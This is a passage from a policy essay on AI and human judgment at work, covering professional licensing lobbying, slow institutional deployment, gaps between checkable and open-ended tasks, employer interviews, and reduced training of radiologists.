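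A law might require "a qualified professional" to approve any diagnosis made with AI. Doctors might lobby for the term to cover only doctors, while hospitals might want it to include nurses, who cost less. An AI company might accept either definition if a quick click counted as approval. All of them could say they were protecting human judgment. The doctors' version might even reduce the number of people who exercise judgment, by excluding nurses who could make good decisions with an AI adviser.

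The history of medical licensing is only indirect evidence about lobbying over AI. But it suggests that before lawmakers reserve a decision for a particular profession, they should ask for evidence about who can make it well. Otherwise a policy intended to support human judgment could mainly protect the income of people who already have a license.

### Whether slow deployment leaves time

Some workplaces may change more slowly than AI research advances. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to transform society, but argue that people and organizations will set the pace more than AI's capabilities will. In their example, AI may find promising drugs much faster, but clinical trials could still take years because of regulation and the need to check for harm. Governments can speed up or redesign such institutions, so they can influence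 how people use AI even if they cannot control what it can do.

Kapoor and colleagues also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. They had AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. This result may not hold for newer models, which the team plans to test. It is compatible with METR's finding of rapid improvement because that finding relies mostly on tasks with clear answers.

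If the difference persists, AI will probably replace human judgment first in work whose results are easy to check. Policymakers would have more time to influence work such as planning a patient's care or a child's education, where good judgment is harder to verify. They would also have less need to subsidize AI advisers for that work, because employers who cared about quality would still want a person to decide.

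Interviews with employers give some support to the idea of gradual change. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) is based on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. The companies reported few layoffs but less hiring, and said that the most valuable uses of AI often required them to reorganize jobs and workplaces. A company redesigning a job has to decide which choices to leave to its staff. Payment rules, purchasing conditions and negotiations with unions could affect that decision more directly than a subsidy to the model's developer. However, all 58 companies were customers of Anthropic, which conducted the interviews, and they may not be typical.

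Less hiring could also do lasting damage without attracting much attention. Anthropic has been hiring for a smaller share of junior technical positions. If hospitals responded to AI by training half as many radiologists, today's radiologists could keep their jobs and their authority, but in 20 years far fewer people would be able to question an AI's diagnosis. The market for tools that advise radiologists would also shrink, so developers would have less reason to make them. A government that relied on slow deployment to give it time would need to keep paying for training in the meantime.

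Employers may use AI for open-ended work even if it performs poorly. They may not notice the errors, or the errors may mainly harm someone else. For example, a patient who wrongly loses insurance coverage can suffer serious harm while the insurer saves money.
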